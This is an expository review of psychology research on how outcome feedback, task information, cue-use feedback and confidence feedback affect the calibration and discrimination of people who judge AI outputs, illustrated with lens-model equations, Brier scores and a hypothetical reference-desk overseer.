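# Which kinds of feedback calibrate human overseers of AI outputs

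## What calibration means and what kinds of feedback exist

Human oversight of AI often consists of one person judging whether an output is right and deciding whether to accept it, as a doctor does with a suggested diagnosis or a programmer with a generated patch. Here, an overseer is anyone who does this. Overseers seldom have time to work out the right answer themselves, so they rely on outward signs of whether an output is right, and much of their skill is knowing how reliable each sign is.

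People learn that kind of skill from feedback, which is information about how their judgments turned out or about the task itself. Psychologists have studied such learning for decades, mostly with tasks that didn't involve computers, and researchers have more recently studied it in people who work with AI advice. The simplest feedback is the right answer, shown after the judgment. The experiments test whether that is enough, or whether people also need an explanation of how the task works and how they themselves use the evidence.

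### An overseer with three cues

An overseer at a reference desk might review an AI system's answers to factual questions and forward the ones that look right. For each answer, the screen shows the AI's stated confidence as a percentage, the source if the AI cited one, and whether the question is about a well-known or an obscure subject. The overseer doesn't look anything up, but uses these three features to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, then accepts or rejects it. Psychologists call such features cues, meaning observable features that carry uncertain information about the truth.

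*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews how well language models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On realistic factual questions, most results fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Some of the models tested are now old, so the range may have changed, but at that level models still give many wrong answers with high confidence.

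This makes the task probabilistic. Suppose that answers with a cited source, a well-known subject and a stated confidence of 95% are right nine times in ten. Accepting them is a sound policy, so an overseer who accepts one that turns out to be false has made no mistake of judgment. Kaufmann (2009), in *Flesh on the bones*, gives the example of a teacher predicting pupils' reading results from what the school knows about them. Even the best teacher may predict badly if most of the variation comes from factors this information does not cover.

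An overseer's trust in a system is distinct from their reliance on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is how the person acts on the advice, whether by following, adjusting or rejecting it. Over-reliance means following a machine that is wrong. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators under-relied on automation by rejecting controllers that could have helped them. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of which outputs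 people accepted.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A person is well calibrated when the probability they assign to outputs being right matches how often those outputs are right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. A person can be perfectly calibrated without being able to discriminate at all, and the reverse is also possible.

In a hypothetical example, three people estimate how likely each of the same 100 answers is to be right, and 80 of the answers are right. Ruth gives every answer an 80% chance. Her calibration is perfect, but her estimates don't help anyone find the 20 errors. Omar gives 80 of the answers a 90% chance, and 72 of those are right. He gives the other 20 a 40% chance, and 8 of those are right. His calibration is also perfect, and the group he rated lower contains 12 of the 20 errors. Ines divides the answers into the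 same two groups as Omar but is overconfident about both, giving them 100% and 60%.

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. For each answer, take the stated probability *f* and subtract *d*, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Square the difference, then average over all the answers. Lower is better. Ruth pays 0.04 for each of the 80 right answers and 0.64 for each of the 20 wrong ones, which averages 0.16. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, describe how the score splits into components, which fit together like this:

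Brier score = variability + calibration error − discrimination

Variability (here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16) depends only on the share of right answers, and the judge cannot change it. Calibration error is the average squared distance between each stated probability and the share of answers that were right at that probability. Discrimination is the average squared distance between those shares and the overall share of 80%.

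| Overseer | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% for all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Omar | 90% for 80 answers, 40% for 20 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Ines | 100% for the same 80, 60% for the same 20 | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.136 |

Omar and Ines discriminate equally well, but they would act differently. If both accept whatever they think is more likely right than wrong, Omar rejects his pile of 20, which stops 12 errors but also rejects 8 good answers. Ines has noticed which answers are weaker but still accepts them all, as Ruth does.

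The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. His original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern value. He scored ten real forecasts at 0.19; it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who had said "30%" every time, as Ruth says 80%, would have scored 0.42, the best score available to someone who cannot tell one occasion from another.

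Like Ruth, people who judge AI answers from the text alone are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they lack her calibration. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants, who could not see that confidence, achieved 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at discriminating. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are well out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the effect of length suggests that people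 may be persuaded by cues that don't help them judge accuracy.

In the same experiments, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved when the researchers kept only the cases in which the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence ("I am not sure" for low confidence, and so on). But this did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions, because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted with a better one.

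Average reliance is a poor measure of calibration. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates the ability to tell whether advice is correct from what signal detection theory calls response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. In that model, a bias towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can do harm when the person is more accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, because neither shows whether a system's design has changed how much evidence people require before they decide. If an experiment reports only that average reliance fell after feedback, readers cannot tell whether the overseers became better at spotting errors or just more wary of all advice.

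### The lens model and its equation

Researchers commonly use the lens model to find out why an overseer discriminates badly. It is a statistical description of judgment that compares how cues relate to the truth with how a person uses them. The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised it to study perception, and Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgment in 1955. In the model, the cues sit like a lens between the truth and the overseer's judgment. Here, the truth is coded as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the judgment is the stated probability.

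Two regressions do the work. A regression finds the weights that, applied to the cues, best reproduce a set of numbers. Run on the truth, it yields the weights that the cues deserve. Run on an overseer's judgments over many cases, it yields the weights that the overseer actually used, whatever the overseer believes about them. Ledyard Tucker published what became the standard equation in 1964, and Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, use it in this form:

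ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- ra is achievement, the correlation between the overseer's judgments and the truth.
- Re is the predictability of the task: how closely the best possible weighting of the cues follows the truth. No amount of skill changes it.
- G is matching, the correlation between what the right weights predict and what the overseer's weights predict. Kaufmann calls it knowledge.
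- Rs is consistency, or how closely the overseer's judgments follow the overseer's own weighting. Someone who says 90% about an answer in the morning and 60% about an identical one in the afternoon loses here.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the overseer picks up something real that the regressions miss, such as an odd turn of phrase that tends to go with errors, or a combination of cues (a source that matters only for obscure questions).

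When C is 0, the second half of the equation is also 0, so achievement is G × Re × Rs. Suppose Re is 0.7 for the reference desk and the cues should get these shares of the total weight: question type 60%, stated confidence 25% and cited source 15%. The overseer is impressed by citations and gives the source 50%, stated confidence 35% and question type only 15%. If the cues are on a common scale and uncorrelated, these two sets of weights give a G of 0.6. The overseer also applies the weights inconsistently from case to case, with an Rs of 0.75. Achievement is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.32.

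Better weights, with G at 0.9, raise achievement to 0.47. Weights of 37% for question type, 33% for stated confidence and 30% for the source are enough to bring G to 0.9, even though they are still far from the right ones. If the overseer also applies the better weights more consistently, with Rs at 0.95, achievement reaches 0.60. Greater consistency without better weights would have raised it only to 0.40, because the terms multiply and a low G reduces the whole product. With perfect weights and perfect consistency, achievement would reach its maximum of 0.70. Improving it further would require giving the overseer a better cue, not more training on these three.

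Real judges have somewhat higher achievement than the invented judge in the example. Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model statistics for 259 task environments from 78 papers and found an average achievement of 0.55, with G at 0.81, Rs at 0.80 and Re at 0.79. C averaged only 0.05, so the example's value of 0 is close to what they found. Judges also lost achievement by applying their weights inconsistently. A formula that applied each judge's own weights with perfect consistency would have achieved 0.64 on average. Most of these were laboratory studies in which the experimenter gave people a short list of cues, whereas an overseer reading free text has to find the cues first.

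### What each kind of feedback shows and what it could change

The experiments use five kinds of feedback. For the overseer at the reference desk they might look like this:

| Kind | Other names in the literature | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | correctness feedback | "You accepted this answer. It was wrong." |
| Task information | environmental feedback | "How much each cue should count: question type 60%, stated confidence 25%, source 15%." |
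| Cue-use feedback | cognitive information | "How much each cue counted for you: source 50%, stated confidence 35%, question type 15%. Your consistency: 0.75." |
| Match feedback | functional validity information | "Your judgments correlate 0.32 with the truth. Your weighting matches the right one at 0.60." |
| Confidence feedback | calibration feedback, performance feedback | "On average you were 92% sure. You were right 80% of the time." |

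Screens of this sort predate the AI systems they would now be used with. In *Reducing the Effect of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback* (Durbin, 1991), sixty students at the Naval Postgraduate School rated job applicants from three scores and tried to match a committee's overall rating. Half could open displays with a bar divided to show how much weight they had been giving each score, a similar bar for the committee, and the ratings they would have given had they applied their own rule consistently. They did better on achievement, matching and consistency than the other half, who saw only the committee's ratings. Because the first half could open every display, the comparison cannot show which one helped.

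Durbin also sorted the displays by the terms of the lens model, following an earlier scheme by Michael Doherty and William Balzer. Task information covers Re and how each cue relates to the truth. Cue-use feedback covers Rs and the person's own weights, and match feedback covers ra, G and C. This sorting shows which term each display describes but not which term it could change, though the equation gives some guidance on that.

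Outcome feedback is the right answer, given after the judgment. In principle, it could improve every part of the judgment that the overseer controls, since a patient overseer with enough right answers could work out how much weight to give each cue. In noisy tasks, however, overseers can fail to learn those weights from it.

Task information tells the overseer how the cues relate to the truth, so it most directly addresses G. It cannot change Re, even when the overseer is shown its value. Knowing Re might still help with Rs, because an overseer who has read that even the best use of these cues leaves some errors has a reason to keep using a good rule after a bad result.

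Cue-use feedback shows people how they have weighted the cues. It could make their judgments more consistent, which would raise Rs. Whether it also raises G depends on what they already know. Someone who believes that citations are the best sign of a right answer will find "Source 50%" sensible, and only a person with some idea of the right weights will see anything to correct. Match feedback, which reports how closely the judgments fit the task, has a similar weakness. A G of 0.60 shows overseers that their judgments fall short, but not whether to rely less on the source or more on the type of question.

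Authors use "cognitive feedback" in two senses. In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) use it to cover task information, cue-use feedback and match feedback. Karelaia and Hogarth use it only for information about the judge's own policy, such as the weights the judge gives to the cues, and exclude task information. If only task information improved judgment in a set of experiments, one author could therefore report from the same results that cognitive feedback works and another that it does not.

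Confidence feedback compares a person's average confidence with their actual accuracy. Unlike the other kinds, it need not change any term of the lens model equation, because correlations don't depend on the overall level of the numbers. The lens model therefore measures discrimination but not calibration. For example, Omar says 90% and 40% about two piles, Ines says 100% and 60% about the same two, and both have an achievement (ra) of exactly 0.50. Ines would receive the message in the last row of the table. If she then lowered both numbers to Omar's, her Brier score would improve but her ra would stay the same.

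Stone and Opel tested whether training affects calibration and discrimination separately. They showed 84 students with no schooling in art history 100 slides of artworks before training and 100 after it, and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of personal advice. Another heard a half-hour lecture on the features that mark each period, which is task information in a broad sense. A control group got neither. On the hard slides, the graph and advice reduced overconfidence from 19 percentage points to 11 but did not improve discrimination. The lecture raised correct answers on those slides from 57% to 71% and the discrimination index from 0.054 to 0.092. It did not reduce overconfidence on the hard slides, and it increased overconfidence on the easy ones from 4 points to 11.

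## Cue-learning experiments: why correct answers teach little in noisy tasks

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether people can learn how much weight each cue deserves from right answers alone. They usually invent the tasks so that participants don't know the weights beforehand. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on the subject. Smedslund's 1955 experiments, among the earliest, showed that people can learn from several uncertain cues at once, but slowly and with large differences between individuals.

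### The task, step by step

Researchers call the standard task multiple-cue probability learning. Holzworth describes a 1965 version by Todd and Hammond in which 72 students estimated a number from each card they saw. The cues were the size of a circle and the positions of a chord across it and a pointer on its edge. The correct number was on the back of the card. To make such a task noisy, an experimenter computes the number from the cues with a fixed formula and then adds a random amount, so even someone who knows the formula can't predict the number exactly.

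Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, used a two-choice task, which is closer to an overseer's decision to accept or reject an output. Each of 972 students completed 300 trials at a screen. In each trial, a square or triangle made of vertical or horizontal bars appeared, and the student had three seconds to predict whether a left or a right arrow would follow. The arrow then appeared for two seconds beside the figure and the prediction, and the next trial began almost at once. Castellan told the students that nobody could expect to be right every time.

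In one of Castellan's two tasks, one feature of the figure carried no information and the other had a correlation of about 0.6 with the arrow. Suppose the useful feature is the direction of the bars. If both directions and both arrows are equally common, a correlation of 0.6 means each direction goes with its usual arrow on 80% of trials. A student who always follows the bars is right 80% of the time, and no strategy does better. A student who knows the odds but tries to guess the exceptions, and so predicts the rarer arrow on 20% of trials, is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

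### Right answers against task information

The best-known result comes from a 1973 experiment by Hammond, Summers and Deane. Thirty students worked on a probabilistic task and received the right answer after every trial, information about the task's properties, or both. According to Holzworth's summary, the right answers were unnecessary for improvement and even impeded it. Every condition included some feedback, so the experiment cannot show that right answers are worse than no feedback. It was also small, with about ten students per condition if the groups were equal.

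Holzworth lists several experiments by other researchers that did include people who saw no outcomes. Schmitt, Coyle and King (1976) gave or withheld outcome feedback, cue-use feedback and task information in every combination, with 160 students. Task information improved matching, the G of the lens model equation, while outcome feedback lowered consistency, Rs. In a similar experiment that Schmitt and Coyle ran with Saari a year later, outcome feedback again lowered consistency but slightly improved matching. The right answers may have taught people something about the weights while making them apply those weights less steadily. Because the terms multiply, the loss in consistency can cancel the gain in matching. If G rises from 0.80 to 0.84 and Rs falls from 0.80 to 0.76, achievement stays about the same.

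Howson's 1977 dissertation, also in Holzworth's list, helps to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of noise. Everyone first received complete instructions about the task. People who then saw noisy outcomes did worse than people who received no feedback. A third group, which received "calculated" feedback (presumably what the task's formula gives before random error is added), did better than both. Feedback on individual cases seems to have helped when each answer reflected only the rule, and to have done harm when it also included random error. In *The Effects of Feedback and Predictability of Human Judgment*, a control group without feedback also did as well as the groups with feedback, or better, once everyone had the same task information.

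Correct answers can also teach little in tasks without noise. Adelman (1981), in *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties*, found that cognitive feedback led to higher achievement than outcome feedback even when the cues predicted the answer perfectly, if the content of the task gave no hint of its structure. One likely reason is that a right answer is a single number that doesn't show how much each cue contributed to it. Lindell (1976) had reported a similar pattern in tasks where every cue had a straight-line relation to the answer. According to Holzworth, cognitive feedback was better even in Lindell's simpler tasks, and its advantage was greatest in the most complex one.

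Adelman's 60 students did just as well with outcome feedback as with cognitive feedback when the content of the task suggested the right structure. In an earlier dissertation, which Holzworth summarises, Adelman also tried content that suggested the wrong structure. Cognitive feedback then did no better than outcome feedback until he took steps to motivate the participants. The overseer at the reference desk sees cues with familiar names, and a name like "stated confidence" suggests that high values are a good sign. An overseer whose expectations are roughly right may need only outcome feedback, but one who wrongly believes that a citation proves an answer correct may disregard a screen that contradicts that belief.

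Castellan's experiment gives reason not to expect much from additional displays. All the students saw the correct arrow after each trial, and most also received periodic messages about how useful each cue was, how they were using it, both, or their percentage correct. None of these messages raised the share of correct predictions. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* reports three experiments on why additional feedback usually helps with numerical cues but often fails with categories such as shapes. It can work with categories too, as long as it helps people infer which outcome each category predicts. A weight of 0.6 for "shape", for example, doesn't show whether a square predicts the left arrow or the right one.

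### Why people abandon good rules

In 1980 Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist who ran many of these experiments, published *In one word: Not from experience*. In Holzworth's summary, the paper argues that nobody has shown that experience improves people's judgments, and that the common belief that it does rests on a mistaken idea of what experience is. Brehmer draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that observations test theories but do not supply them. On this view, outcomes can help people only after they have thought of the right kind of rule, and people test their rules badly because they look for confirming cases, assume causes and disregard negative evidence.

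The kinds of rules people try also make learning harder. Alm and Brehmer (1982) asked 48 students to say what rules they were considering. The students had few ideas and often went back to ones they had already discarded. They behaved much the same whether the cue had a correlation of 0.40 with the answer or the task was entirely random. In a 1981 experiment by Kuylenstierna and Brehmer, also described in Holzworth, memory aids and instructions about the statistical nature of the task improved performance somewhat. But the students still tried complicated rules that would account for the random fluctuations, instead of settling on the best rule, which was a straight line.

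The evidence that telling people to expect errors helps them is poor. In four experiments with 132 students, Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978) found that information about the task's probabilistic nature did not make students adopt a statistical strategy. Explicit instructions to use one did not improve their performance either. In an earlier experiment that Holzworth lists, students who knew how large an error to expect from the best strategy did worse than students who did not. Brehmer and Kuylenstierna concluded that people lack the mental capacity to carry out a statistical strategy. However, these tasks required people to find a rule as well as stick to it, so the results may apply less to an overseer who already has one.

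In 1986, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave students a rule that was right 70% of the time. They told some students that this was about as well as anyone could do, urged others to beat it, and warned a third group that abandoning the rule would probably lead to poor results. The students who got the warning did best. Those told that 70% was about the limit did as badly as those urged to beat it. Cash rewards also lowered performance. In Holzworth's account, the students who did worse changed strategy more often after a wrong judgment. By simple calculation, someone who drops a 70% rule the first time it fails has an 83% chance of dropping it within five cases. In a second experiment, people who had expertise, or thought they had, used the rule less than others and did worse.

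Experience of this kind can still make people feel more competent. Armelius (1979) found that students' confidence followed how well they believed they were doing, not how well they did. In Howson's study, as summarized by Holzworth, people who began to see noisy outcomes after working without feedback thought their accuracy was rising, but it fell. Those who stopped receiving feedback improved, though they thought they were getting worse.

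### When nobody checks the rejected answers

In cue-learning experiments, participants usually see the right answer after every trial, whatever they said. Outside the lab, an overseer's own decisions often determine which answers anyone checks. At a reference desk, for example, a reader who receives a false answer may complain, but a true answer that the overseer rejects never reaches a reader and goes unchecked.

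Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right and an overseer forwards 60 of the 100 roughly at random. About 48 of the forwarded answers will be right, so the overseer hears of four successes for every failure and may think the screening works. About 32 of the 40 rejected answers are also right, but nobody counts them. A second overseer, who is somewhat able to tell right answers from wrong ones, also forwards 60, and 54 of those are right. An overseer with no skill would have the same 90% record if the AI were right 90% of the time, so somebody has to check rejected answers too to find out whether a good record comes from the overseer's skill or the AI's accuracy.

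Einhorn and Hogarth used this problem in 1978 to help explain why people stay confident in poor judgment. *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) cites their work as one of the early warnings that outcomes can mislead. Holzworth summarises a related finding from Camerer's 1981 dissertation, that people became overconfident when outcomes depended on their judgments rather than on the cues.

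Selective feedback also lets mistaken beliefs persist. An overseer who rejects every answer that lacks a citation never finds out that many of those answers were right, and will keep rejecting them even after an update makes the AI reliable on such questions. Checking a random sample of the rejected answers would reveal the mistake, but it requires looking up answers that nobody plans to use.

### How many checked answers it takes

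Even an overseer with a perfect memory and no biases would need a lot of outcomes. Suppose that the desk should use an AI only if it is right more than 70% of the time, and that its true rate is 80%. The usual calculation asks how many checked answers, *n*, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while allowing a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. With *p* for the true rate and *s* for the standard,

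n = [1.96 × √(s(1 − s)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² ÷ (p − s)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With a standard of 0.70 and a true rate of 0.80, the formula gives (0.898 + 0.336)² ÷ 0.01, or about 150 checked answers. Smaller samples can easily mislead. For example, an AI that is right 80% of the time has about one chance in five of getting 14 or fewer out of 20 answers right, and would then look no better than the standard.

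Learning a cue takes longer, because the overseer has to compare two unknown rates. If the AI is right on 80% of questions about well-known subjects and 70% of questions about obscure ones, the overseer needs to check about 290 answers of each type to detect that gap with the same certainty. An overseer who checks ten answers a day, split evenly between the two types, would need almost twelve working weeks to learn this one cue, provided that the AI doesn't change in the meantime.

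An overseer doesn't need that much certainty to act. The option that looks better after 50 cases will be the right choice more often than not, and mistakes may do little harm. But an overseer who revises the rule after every few outcomes will mostly be reacting to chance. Pooling the outcomes is probably a better use of them. Thirty overseers who each see 20 checked answers have 600 between them, enough to estimate the gap if the two types are evenly represented. Someone who pooled their records could give all of them this estimate as task information, which none of them could have learned alone.

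### Where outcome feedback does teach

People do learn from right answers when the signal is strong and the rule is simple. In 1965 Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues and the right answer after each prediction. Their predictions reached a correlation of 0.73 with the truth, when the best possible was 0.83. They weighted the cues 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, in the right order and close to the ideal weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Holzworth lists a companion study in which 29 nurses learned the order of three cues by weight within 20 trials. When the experimenters then moved the weight from the first cue to the third, the nurses took between 41 and 60 trials to learn the new order.

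An overseer's cues are often weaker than those. If a model's confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, and 80% of the answers are right, the AUCs that Yona and colleagues report correspond to correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.5 between confidence and truth. Alm and Brehmer's students learned little, if anything, from a cue with a correlation of 0.40. Overseers are better off if they have several useful cues or already know whether each cue suggests a right or a wrong answer.

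The shape of the relation between the cues and the answer also matters. In a 1987 experiment by Brehmer, 32 students quickly learned tasks in which the answer rose or fell steadily with the cues, but did not learn the others at all. Holzworth also summarises work by Wigton, Patil and Hoellerich in which medical students practised diagnosing urinary tract infections from simulated cases. Students who saw only the outcomes partly corrected the weights they gave to the most important signs, but hardly changed how they used the less important ones. Students who could compare their own weights with the correct ones improved much faster.

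Joshua Klayman thought that the standard task, by giving people a fixed list of cues, leaves out something they are good at. Much learning outside the laboratory consists of finding cues nobody has pointed out. In his 1988 study, 36 students learned to predict a computer display whose behaviour depended partly on such cues. Holzworth reports that the students used the outcomes to discover some of these cues, and did so more effectively when they could design their own trials. This may be the best argument for showing right answers to overseers who read free text, because a table of weights cannot include a cue that its makers have not noticed.

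How severely a system scores errors also affects learning. Hogarth and colleagues had people see one number, *W*, and choose another, *Q*. The best choice, *D*, depended on *W* with some random error. Participants never saw *D*. They saw only their points, which the researchers calculated like this:

Points = 500 − a(Q − D)²

The value of *a* set the severity. With *a* at 0.01, a choice that missed by 50 still earned 475 points, but with *a* at 0.50 the same choice lost 750. If *a* had been zero, everyone would have received 500 points every time and learned nothing. Across five experiments, people did best at intermediate severity. Mild scoring gives people little to learn from, while severe scoring does harm, the researchers suggest, because bad scores prompt people to switch strategies, even good ones. Financial incentives helped under lenient scoring but not under severe scoring. When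 the researchers removed the negative effects of severity, performance rose as severity increased. Overseers who get a large red warning for every wrong acceptance might learn more from the same outcomes if the screen also showed how often a sound policy fails, but Brehmer's results give reason to test this before relying on it.

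## Reviews and the baseball experiments: which part of cognitive feedback helps

Many experiments on cognitive feedback gave people several displays at once. A participant might see the right weights for the cues, their own weights, and a score for how well the two agreed. If their judgments then improved, as they did in Durbin's experiment with job applicants, nobody could tell which display had helped.

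In 1989 Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the research and divided cognitive feedback into task information, cue-use feedback and match feedback. The review suggested that task information was the part that improved performance, according to Balzer and colleagues, who tested the idea three years later. The review could not establish this because the experiments it compared differed in their tasks and participants as well as in their feedback.

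### The baseball experiments

For the test, 133 undergraduates predicted the number of wins for major league baseball teams. They came back a week later, received feedback and made the predictions again. The researchers had randomly assigned each student to one of five conditions:

- task information
- cue-use feedback
- task information and cue-use feedback
- task information, cue-use feedback and match feedback
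- no feedback

All three groups that received task information did better than the group with no feedback, both on correlation-based measures such as achievement and on the accuracy of their predictions. Students who received only cue-use feedback did no better than students who received no feedback. Adding cue-use feedback to task information, with or without match feedback, brought no further improvement. The group with no feedback is important because everyone did the task twice, and practice alone can make people more consistent.

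The lens model may explain why cue-use feedback added so little to task information. If the overseer at the reference desk read the right weights and moved only halfway towards them, G would rise from 0.60 to 0.90. Because G cannot exceed 1, also showing the overseer their own weights could then add at most 0.10.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from cue-use feedback. If the groups were equal, each had about 27 students. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation. No group received match feedback without the other two kinds, so the results can't show what it does by itself. The students also made their second predictions in the same session as the feedback, so they may have followed the right weights as an instruction without learning them well enough to use a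 month later.

Balzer and colleagues also asked the students how understandable and helpful they found the feedback. Their answers did not differ between the kinds of feedback, although only some kinds had improved predictions. An organisation that asks its overseers which feedback screen they find most helpful might therefore learn little about which one works.

Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, repeated the experiment with 323 students. They kept the task, the procedure and the four kinds of feedback, but had no group without feedback. They also varied the presentation, showing some students numbers and text and others graphs, and giving some a more elaborate version. With these variations pooled, each kind of feedback had about 80 students, enough to detect a difference of slightly under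 half a standard deviation. Task information was again necessary for improvement. Format and amount of elaboration had little effect on performance or on the students' reactions. For the reference desk, this suggests that showing the overseer the right weights matters much more than whether the screen shows them as percentages or as a divided bar.

### Judging strangers' incomes

A later experiment found that cue-use feedback can help when people also receive task information. In *To thy own self be true* (Youmans and Stone, 2005), participants estimated the incomes of people who had answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, then received feedback and estimated the same incomes again. As in the baseball experiments, task information made the estimates more accurate, and cue-use feedback alone had little effect. But participants who received both kinds improved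 more than those in any other condition, including those who received task information alone.

Youmans and Stone measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the estimates and the truth. A standard way to break it down is

Mean squared error = (M − T)² + (s − t)² + 2(1 − ra) × s × t

Here *M* and *T* are the averages of the estimates and of the true values, and *s* and *t* are their standard deviations. The first term measures whether someone guesses too high or too low overall. The second compares how widely the estimates and the true values are spread. Only the third term includes achievement, ra.

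Suppose that true incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, and that a judge's estimates have the right average, the same spread and an achievement of 0.5. In thousands of dollars, the mean squared error is 2 × 0.5 × 30 × 30 = 900, so the typical miss is $30,000. Someone who guessed the average income for everyone would do equally well. If the judge moves every estimate halfway towards the average, achievement remains 0.5, but the mean squared error drops to 675 and the typical miss to about $26,000. The judge was picking up real differences between people but exaggerating them. Greater consistency could reduce the error further. If it raised achievement to 0.6 and the judge set the spread of the estimates to $18,000, the best value for that achievement, the typical miss would be $24,000.

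Task information had both effects in the experiment. It made participants' estimates less spread out and led them to apply their own rules more consistently. Achievement alone would not have shown the first improvement, just as it would not show the improvement in Ines's Brier score if she lowered her two probabilities.

A difference between the tasks is the more likely reason that cue-use feedback added a benefit in this experiment but not in the baseball one. The choice of measure probably doesn't explain it, because Balzer and colleagues also measured the accuracy of predictions. Most people have firm ideas about who earns a lot, and they may keep applying those ideas after reading the right weights. Seeing their own weights would then show them that they had changed less than they thought. Adelman's finding that the content of a task affects which feedback works also makes this explanation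 plausible.

Irrelevant details may be another reason. Youmans and Stone included "dilution" scenarios, in which useless information weakens the effect of useful information on a judgment. People can intend to ignore a detail and still let it influence them. Durbin describes a 1984 experiment in which Gaeth and Shanteau asked trained judges to assess soil texture. Moisture is irrelevant to texture, but it affected their assessments. Lectures and interactive training both reduced its influence and improved accuracy, and the benefit lasted for at least a year. At the reference desk, answer length might have the same effect. An overseer who has read that length deserves no weight may not notice that long answers still seem more convincing, and a screen reading "Length: 20%" would make this visible.

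The two experiments differed in too many ways to directly support either explanation. But once an organisation has worked out the right weights, it can easily add the overseer's own, because software that records the cues and the decisions can calculate them. Working out the right weights is harder, because it requires outputs that somebody has checked.

### What five decades of lens model studies add

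The baseball result comes from a single task, so it might not apply to others. Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis covers 259 environments, each a task or an experimental condition. Environments had an average of 19 participants, who made 88 judgments each, and the total was almost 320,000 judgments. Achievement averaged 0.55, but it depends partly on how predictable each task was. To isolate the part that depends on the person, Karelaia and Hogarth multiplied matching by consistency. This product, G × Rs, is the achievement a person would have if the cues predicted the outcome perfectly, and it averaged 0.66.

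People matched the task less well when they had more cues. G averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. After allowing for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their rules more consistently than novices but did not weight the cues any more accurately. An overseer with years of practice may therefore still need task information.

Across all the environments, the predictability of the task had almost no correlation with matching (−0.01) or consistency (0.08), which fits poorly with the idea that noise prevents people from using good rules. But in the 45 field studies with the necessary data, people were more consistent when the task was more predictable (a correlation of 0.52). The laboratory studies showed no such relation.

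Karelaia and Hogarth measured learning by comparing people's first and last blocks of trials in 163 environments, where people completed 103 trials on average. Overall, G × Rs rose by 0.20 and achievement by 0.18, but the gains differed by type of feedback. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the reported averages, and the final column shows how much of the distance between the starting level and a perfect 1 people covered.

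| Feedback | Environments | G × Rs at the start | Gain | G × Rs at the end | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 55% |
| Outcome feedback | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 36% |
| Cue-use feedback | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 48% |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 54% |

Task information came with the largest gain and outcome feedback with the smallest of the four, even though people who received outcome feedback had the most trials (115 on average, compared with 77 for those with no feedback). Because the studies used different tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth used regressions to control for the starting level, the number of trials, the number and type of cues, the participants' expertise and other features. With these controls, task information added between 0.08 and 0.12 to the gain in G × Rs, depending on the method. Karelaia and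 Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback or cue-use feedback helped. They did not conclude that outcome feedback does harm, since the starting levels and other differences between the tasks could explain its small gain.

### How strong is the case for task information?

The raw gains are weak evidence that task information helps. People who received it started lowest, so they had the most room to improve, and they finished no higher than the other groups. As a share of that room, they improved about as much as people who received no feedback. Some of their gain may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to rise when measured again.

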